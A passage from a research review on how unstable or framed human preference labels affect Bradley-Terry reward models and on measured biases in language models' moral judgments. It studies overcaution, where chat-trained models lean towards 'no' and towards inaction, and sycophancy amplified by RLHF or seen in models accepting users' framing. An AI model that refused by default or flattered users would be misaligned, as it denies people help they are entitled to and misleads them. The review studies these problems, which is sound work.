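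They proved that a Bradley-Terry model then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average share of wins against the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give each answer any score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a short version of the proof. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each answer must equal the number it actually had, because if the model predicted too few, raising that answer's score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the ranking by score has to match the ranking by average wins.

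The Borda count can favour an answer that loses a direct comparison. Suppose a project uses two instructions without recording which one produced each label, and all raters who read the same instruction agree.

| Instruction | Share of labels | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more helpful? | 60% | A, then B, then C |
| Which answer is less risky? | 40% | B, then C, then A |

A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B beats C every time. The average win rates are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, so B gets the highest score even though A wins most comparisons against each of the others. The fitted model would predict that raters choose B over A about 58% of the time, but they actually do so 40% of the time. More labels would only reduce the random variation in the model's scores.

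According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), one known weakness of training on combined preferences is that it can pass over an option that beats every other one. The result also depends on which answers are compared. Without C, the same raters would put A ahead of B by 60 to 40. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, the Borda count depends on the set of answers that the developer draws comparisons from, so a weak answer that hardly anyone would choose can decide which of two good ones scores higher.

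The mix of instructions also affects which response gets the higher score. A beats B in a direct contest once more than half of the labels come from the "helpful" instruction, but it gets the higher score only when more than two thirds do.

Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if it adds independent random variation to each answer's value, with the same distribution for every answer, the scores rank the answers by their average value. Moods and lapses of attention may come close to meeting this condition, but a frame does not, because it raises or lowers the value of particular kinds of answer together.

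They also proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. In their example, most users of a college advice chatbot are well off and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, while the minority who need the grant benefit greatly. The labels favour leaving the grant out, although including it has the higher average value. For frames, however, average value would not be an ideal target either, because if one of the instructions distorts people's judgment, the average still includes the distortion.

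A proposed partial remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that something unrecorded is affecting the raters' choices. It doesn't identify the cause, so the developer still has to find out whether raters disagree about values or have read different instructions.

### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | What it deals with | What it leaves |
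|---|---|---|
| More raters | Random slips | Anything that affects all raters alike |
| Balanced sides | The advantage of one position | Slightly smaller score differences |
| A separate shuffle for each rater | The influence of one particular earlier case | The influence of the queue as a whole |
| Several paraphrases per item | Wording effects that differ between paraphrases | A slant that the paraphrases share |
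| Repeated items | Uncertainty about how often raters change their answers | The changes themselves, unless the developer adjusts for them |
| A model term for each rater | Differences in carelessness or side habits | Errors that raters have in common |
| A model term for each frame | Differences between the recorded frames | The question of which frame is neutral |

Software can randomly choose the side, order and paraphrase each rater sees without collecting extra labels, as long as it records those choices. Paraphrases take some effort to write, but a few may be enough. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) averaged AI judges' scores over up to ten orderings. Among the judges that benefited, about two thirds of the improvement came by the third ordering and 85% by the fifth. Random orderings did almost as well as perfectly balanced ones. These results concern order and AI judges, so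 they are only a rough guide to how many paraphrases to use with human raters.

Repeating items uses part of the labeling budget, but the results help the developer decide how to spend the rest. Suppose raters contradict themselves on 10% of repeats, while two paraphrases of the instruction produce majorities 15 points apart. Inconsistency at that rate raises the number of labels needed by only a quarter, so adding raters would help little. The money would be better spent on finding out why the two wordings give different results. If raters contradicted themselves on 35% of repeats and the majorities were only 2 points apart, it would be better spent on more labels.

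### When a richer model is enough

Ghafouri and colleagues emphasize better data collection, but they consider the objection that a richer noise model might account for any structure in the errors, since statisticians can already add terms for individual raters and items to the Bradley-Terry model. They reply that non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different treatment, which a single noise model cannot provide, and that a standard noise model is poorly suited to errors that lean in one direction.

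The second part of this reply is too strong, because a model with a position term can handle a directional error. When Liu and colleagues added the term to models of 65,208 AI judgments, prediction error on new comparisons fell by 14% to 23%. On one dataset, the top-ranked system changed to the one human voters had ranked first.

The data must contain the contrast that the term is supposed to capture. If every rater reads the same instruction, A's quality, the instruction or any combination of the two could explain the 60% support for A equally well.

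Liu and colleagues give a similar example with two AI judges that each choose between the same two answers and split their choices evenly. The answers may be equally good, or one may be one point better, so that an unbiased judge would choose it 73% of the time, but both judges are biased against it by exactly one point. The software may not warn the developer that the data fit both explanations, because programs often include a penalty that keeps estimates small, and this penalty selects one explanation anyway.

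Terms for individual raters also have limits. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that when raters have different preferences, pairwise choices alone are not enough to determine how those preferences are distributed, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. An even split between A and B might mean that every rater is undecided or that two firm camps are equally large. Asking each rater about the same pair more than once can help distinguish these cases for that pair, which is impossible with only one label per rater and pair.

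Even a well-designed dataset can't identify the neutral point for wording, as it can for position. Swapping two answers exactly reverses the advantage of the favoured side, so the neutral point for position lies halfway between the two results. Nothing guarantees that "saved" and "die" have equal and opposite effects. In the philosophers' answers, the gamble's score differs by about 2.1 points between the two descriptions. If both distort the choice equally, about 57% would choose the gamble under a neutral description. If "saved" is already neutral, 32% would, and if "die" is, 79% would. All three assumptions fit the labels equally well, so the developer has to choose between them on other grounds.

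## What do reward models and language models take over from unstable labels?

Developers have to train on the labels they have, so it matters how much label instability a reward model can tolerate and whether they would notice if it made the model worse. Wu, whose participants seldom objected when a page showed an answer they hadn't chosen as their choice, also tested this by deliberately corrupting labels.

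### Swapping labels at random

Wu took 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers that Anthropic had released with raters' choices, and randomly swapped the winner and loser in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained reward models of two sizes on each version, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and one with 2 billion, and tested them all on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs.

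Developers normally check a reward model's accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%. The margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, shrank much faster. It halved with 16.3% of labels swapped in the smaller model and with 32.6% in the larger one.

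The Bradley-Terry formula predicts something similar. Random swaps shrink an answer's lead without reversing it, so a perfectly fitted model's score gap would halve at a swap rate of 25% when two answers are nearly equal, and at about 19% when nine in ten raters prefer one of them. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it declines much more slowly as swaps increase. A smaller score gap is not necessarily harmful by itself, since a developer can multiply all the scores by two.

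The changes in the models' preferences on individual pairs are more worrying. When 10% of its training labels were swapped, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 11.3% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Two reward models can therefore be almost equally accurate and still disagree on one pair in nine, although two models trained on the same clean labels would probably disagree on some pairs too.

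Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen answers with an uncorrupted reward model. Selection helped less as Wu swapped more labels, and at 50%, where the labels are random, it did no better than choosing an answer at random. The corrupted models' own scores still rose as they had more answers to pick from, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the answers were improving. Wu did not train a language model on the corrupted scores, and companies typically use larger reward models than these.

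### Why close pairs matter

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, chosen by margin instead of at random. In both sizes of model, swapping the labels of the pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal mostly intact, while swapping those of the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. The smaller model changed its preferred answer on 23% of test pairs after the large-margin swap and on 40% after the small-margin swap, close to the 44% it changed when half of all labels were swapped at random.

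Moral judgments seem to be least stable when the two options are close. In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney studies, people changed their answers mainly when neither patient had an obvious claim. If Wu's result also holds for moral judgments, a given number of reversed labels will do more damage in a set of moral comparisons than the same number spread evenly over all kinds of question.

Wu's test probably overstates the danger, because it reversed every label on the close pairs. Raters who waver at random go against their usual choice at most half the time. If they chose at random on the closest 30% of pairs, about 15% of all labels would be reversed, and the model would learn nothing from those pairs, rather than the opposite of what raters prefer. It is also unclear why close pairs matter so much, since one would expect a reversed label on a clear pair to mislead the model more.

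Artificial swaps also differ from framing effects because they reverse labels regardless of which answer was favoured. An instruction that stresses caution would mainly reverse labels that favoured the bolder answer. A reward model could fit those slanted labels with a wide margin and high accuracy, because the test labels would normally come from raters who had read the same instruction.

### What noise-robust training assumes

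Several research groups have modified the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, so that wrong labels do less harm. Robust DPO, for example, corrects for a known rate of random labelling errors. A 2026 method by Xu and colleagues, which Wu cites, is instance-dependent, meaning that it allows the chance of a wrong label to vary between comparisons. That suits moral labels better, since raters waver more on some pairs than on others.

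According to Wu, all these methods assume that the errors follow a pattern an algorithm can identify and correct. Random mistakes often meet this condition, but a bias shared by every rater does not.

The results that Wu cites reflect this difference. Shen and colleagues found that reward models withstand random flipping of up to about 30% to 40% of labels. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that uncorrected errors in the reward weaken the training signal and lead to a strictly worse model. Shapira and colleagues (2026) found that RLHF can amplify sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, when raters' labels are biased in its favour. Tolerance of random flips therefore gives little reassurance to a developer whose raters all share a bias.

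Large errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. Correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, changed the winner in nearly half of the examples. Wu reports that the bug was found only through manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

### Asking reward models for the best and the worst thing

Researchers can also look for framing effects in existing reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten of them, "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" and then the same question with "worst". Because reward models score answers instead of writing them, the researchers had each model score every entry in its vocabulary (about 128,000 to 256,000 words and fragments) as a possible reply.

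The researchers compared the scores with two lists in which human experts had classified words by how positive or negative they are. When the question asked for the best thing, nine of the ten models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst, the pattern reversed on average, but only in five of the individual models. Some replies, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both questions.

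Christian and colleagues compare this to human framing effects, but the two questions call for different answers, so a good reward model should score "love" and "murder" differently on each. It also makes sense for a reward model to distinguish most finely among the replies that could be right. In the human effect they describe, people choose a holiday by its attractions and cancel one by its drawbacks. Shafir reported this effect in 1993, and attempts to replicate it have mostly failed.

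They also suggest that asking raters only which answer is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models insensitive to differences among bad answers. To test this, a researcher would have to train one reward model on each kind of label, using the same pairs of answers, because scores from finished models can't settle the question.

### Saying no to both questions

Evidence of wording effects is stronger for language models themselves. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes research that gives a simple example. You are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The language models tended to answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the meeting to help and when asked whether to stay in the meeting rather than help.

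Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder published that research in 2025, after an earlier version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024). They gave moral dilemmas to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and to samples of 285, 474 and 491 people. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they more often endorsed doing nothing. Unlike people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so reversing the question could reverse their advice. The models showed both biases again on everyday dilemmas adapted from an internet forum.

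*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same lean towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes and no raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

A "no" to a moral question can combine a judgment against the act with a bias toward the word "no" and a bias toward whichever option comes last. Huang (2026) separated these effects in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* by asking ten newer models about twenty dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. The trials varied whether the question said "approve" or "oppose", which option came first, and whether the options were yes and no or neutral labels such as A and B.

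The results differed sharply between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards "no", on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias in either direction. The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this and its place on the page for 0.21. With neutral labels, the model had almost no tendency to reject. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked nearly unbiased in the usual yes/no test, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whether that meant approving of the act or opposing it.

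Letting the models reason reduced some of these effects but not others. Asking for a decision in free text worked better. Two other models classified the written decisions and agreed on 99.3% of them. The decisions also closely matched the numerical ratings given by the models that wrote them.

Huang also found that wording and position mattered most where a model's own ratings of the two courses of action were nearly equal. People waver most on close cases too, but this doesn't show that models learned the pattern from people. Any small influence, whatever its source, will change a choice mainly when the options are already close.

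### Do models rank moral wrongs consistently?

If betraying a friend is worse than breaking a promise, and breaking a promise is worse than telling a white lie, then betraying a friend should be worse than telling a white lie. Choices that follow this pattern are transitive, and no ranking can represent choices that don't. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, November 2026) tested five models on pairs of short stories, each about a different kind of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness or disloyalty. The stories came in six sets, from most to least severe. Each model saw every pair in both orders and had to choose which wrong was worse.

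In only 36 of the 60 resulting sets of choices did the model follow a single ranking more than half the time on every pair. Only 8 sets passed when the threshold was nine times in ten. Reversing the order within the pairs changed the outcome in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of seven wrongs in one order and as the second least serious in the other. Most of the changes may have been smaller, since the 26 include cases where, for example, two adjacent items swapped places.

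When Wasson and colleagues averaged over the story sets and both orders of the options, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking with physical harm at the top. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Averaging over both orders gives each equal influence, but here it also hid how much the order mattered. The test used each model's first word, before any reasoning, so it may exaggerate the inconsistency of models that reason before they answer.

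Even trivial changes of format can shift language models' moral choices. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to shift them, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views do not hold.

Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, varied the number of options instead, using 1,079 everyday dilemmas. GPT-4o rarely chose the action based on sanctity when it had several to choose from, but agreed with that action fairly often when it was the only option. These answers may be consistent, since an action can be acceptable without being the best available. Llama 3 70B's answers are harder to reconcile, because it often chose the action based on respect for authority from a longer list but rejected that action when it was the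 only option.

Order and wording explain only some of the inconsistency. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models which of two people a runaway car should hit. One model would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. Such cycles remained when the wording and order were fixed, and they were too frequent to be random noise around one ranking.

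Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings, learned from millions of writers with incompatible values and from raters who apply different standards. Their experiment did not test where the rankings came from. They also found cycles when models compared the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes, and people's conflicting values can hardly explain those cycles.

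### Steadier answers are not always better ones

A developer can train a model to be less affected by the order of the options it judges. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind trained a small Gemma model to argue about 156 moral dilemmas from classic literature. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and then judged every pair in both orders. If its verdict depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie. The reward came from the model's own verdicts, without new human labels.

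On 680 ambiguous dilemmas held out of training, reversing the options changed the model's choice 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterwards. But on 1,391 posts from people asking for advice, the share of replies that accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. This measures whether a reply goes along with the assumptions in the user's account, not whether a verdict changes when the same facts are described in other words. When a larger model scored the same replies, the increase was 4.3 points. Accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

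Showing the untrained model four worked examples had a more extreme effect. Order then changed only 2.1% of the model's choices, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts. Evidently, a model can become much less sensitive to order while becoming more suggestible in other ways.

The training also made the model less consistent as a judge. When it compared pairs of arguments written by people, its preference depended on their order in about 30% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterwards. A developer who used it to label data would therefore get more order-dependent labels, even though its answers to dilemmas had become steadier.

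### What can pass from a rater to a model?

A language model's sensitivity to wording or order could come from its pretraining text, from preference labels, or from how the network processes a sequence of words, for instance by giving more weight to the words that come last. Any of these could produce a shift like the one seen in people, so the source cannot be identified from the resemblance alone.

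If raters favour the left-hand answer, a reward model cannot learn to favour the left, because it scores one answer at a time and receives no information about the rater's screen. It may still learn whatever the left-hand answers had in common. Labels could also teach a chatbot to choose the first option in a user's question, but only if the training prompts contained lists of options and raters preferred replies that picked the first one.

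The instructions that raters read are also missing from the model's input. If an instruction makes raters more cautious, the model learns to be more cautious too. It may then give the same slanted answer however users phrase their questions, and so pass any test for framing effects.

Labels can teach a model a framing effect if the frame is part of the prompt. Suppose some users ask about an operation that 90% of patients survive, and others ask about one that kills 10%. Raters prefer the reply that recommends surgery when the prompt mentions survival, and the reply that advises against it when the prompt mentions death. The reward model receives both the prompt and the reply, so it can learn that whether surgery is the better advice depends on the frame. To detect this, researchers would need to know which frames the training prompts contained and how raters responded to each.

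### Comparing models before and after training

One way to find the source of a model's biases is to test it at different stages of training. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that Cheung and her colleagues did this with Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, but the version that had only been pretrained did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on people's answers in psychology experiments.

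This is good evidence that chat training brought out the biases, but chat training combines imitation of sample answers with preference training, and the comparison cannot show which of the two was responsible. The result for Centaur and the absence of a yes–no bias in people also count against the idea that the model simply copied a human wording effect. Raters who did not have this bias themselves might still have rewarded cautious replies, many of which say "no", but the experiment did not test this.

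The developers of the OLMo models release a version from each stage of training, which lets researchers separate the stages more finely. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a bias towards harmless options across the training of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo chat model. The bias stayed flat through pretraining and imitation training, then jumped at preference training. A related model, trained to reason, went through the same stages without acquiring the bias. Its preference data contrasted a strong reasoner's work with a weak one's, whereas the chat model's data ranked replies to users. This difference suggests that the content of the comparisons caused the jump.

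Preference training does not always make models more cautious. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) found that when a question put the model in the position of acting, its slight lean towards the morally violating option grew from 0.021 to 0.033 during preference training. This result does not identify human raters as the source, since preference data can also come from AI judges or from a rule that always labels the stronger model's answer as better. Bias can also grow in stages without preference labels. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), the total bias in a smaller OLMo model rose from 35.8% to 46.2% during preference training, and then to 51.5% in a final stage that rewards answers a program can check.

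### Swapping the data or the base model

A stronger design changes one factor and holds the others fixed. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained each of two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on its own instruction data and on the other's, running each combination three times. They measured 32 cognitive biases, including the framing effect. Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data, and the same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

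The results from Itzhak and colleagues help explain how a bias can depend on a pretrained model that doesn't show it. On one test of whether believable conclusions sway a model's judgment of valid arguments, the pretrained versions of OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero. After instruction training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When they swapped the instruction data, most OLMo models still scored negative on such tests and most T5 models still scored positive. Chat training may similarly have brought out a tendency already latent in Llama 3.1 rather than creating it.

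Even this design does not isolate the effect of pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, and so in how they process a prompt. The study tested instruction data, not preference labels, and few of the biases were moral. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites two other studies with opposite results for instruction training. In one, intuitive biases of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. In the other, instruction training introduced biases that the base model lacked.

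*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that differences in values between the Llama and Gemma families persisted when reward models built on them were trained on identical preference data. Christian and colleagues had seen signs of this in two reward models from a single developer. The Gemma-based model scored words like "love" and "wonder" highest, while the Llama-based model put "freedom" first. Two developers could therefore use the same labels and get reward models that favor different values. These findings concern which values the models favor and don't show how the models respond to a change of frame.

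The most informative experiments on position effects swap the order and labels of the options while keeping their content the same, as Huang did. Some models' bias towards the first or last option reversed when the labels changed, which is hard to explain as a fixed habit learned from raters. But because such tests examine only the finished model, they cannot show whether the bias came from training text or from the network's design.

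None of these experiments traces a moral framing effect from raters' labels into a finished model. To test this, a researcher could randomly assign raters to two descriptions of the same moral choices, have both groups compare the same pairs of replies, and train copies of one base model on each group's labels. Each model would then answer new questions under both descriptions. Training models on labels from two more groups, both given the same description, would show how much the models differ by chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have shown that wording can change labels, and Wu has shown that changed labels alter a reward model's preferences, but these were separate experiments.
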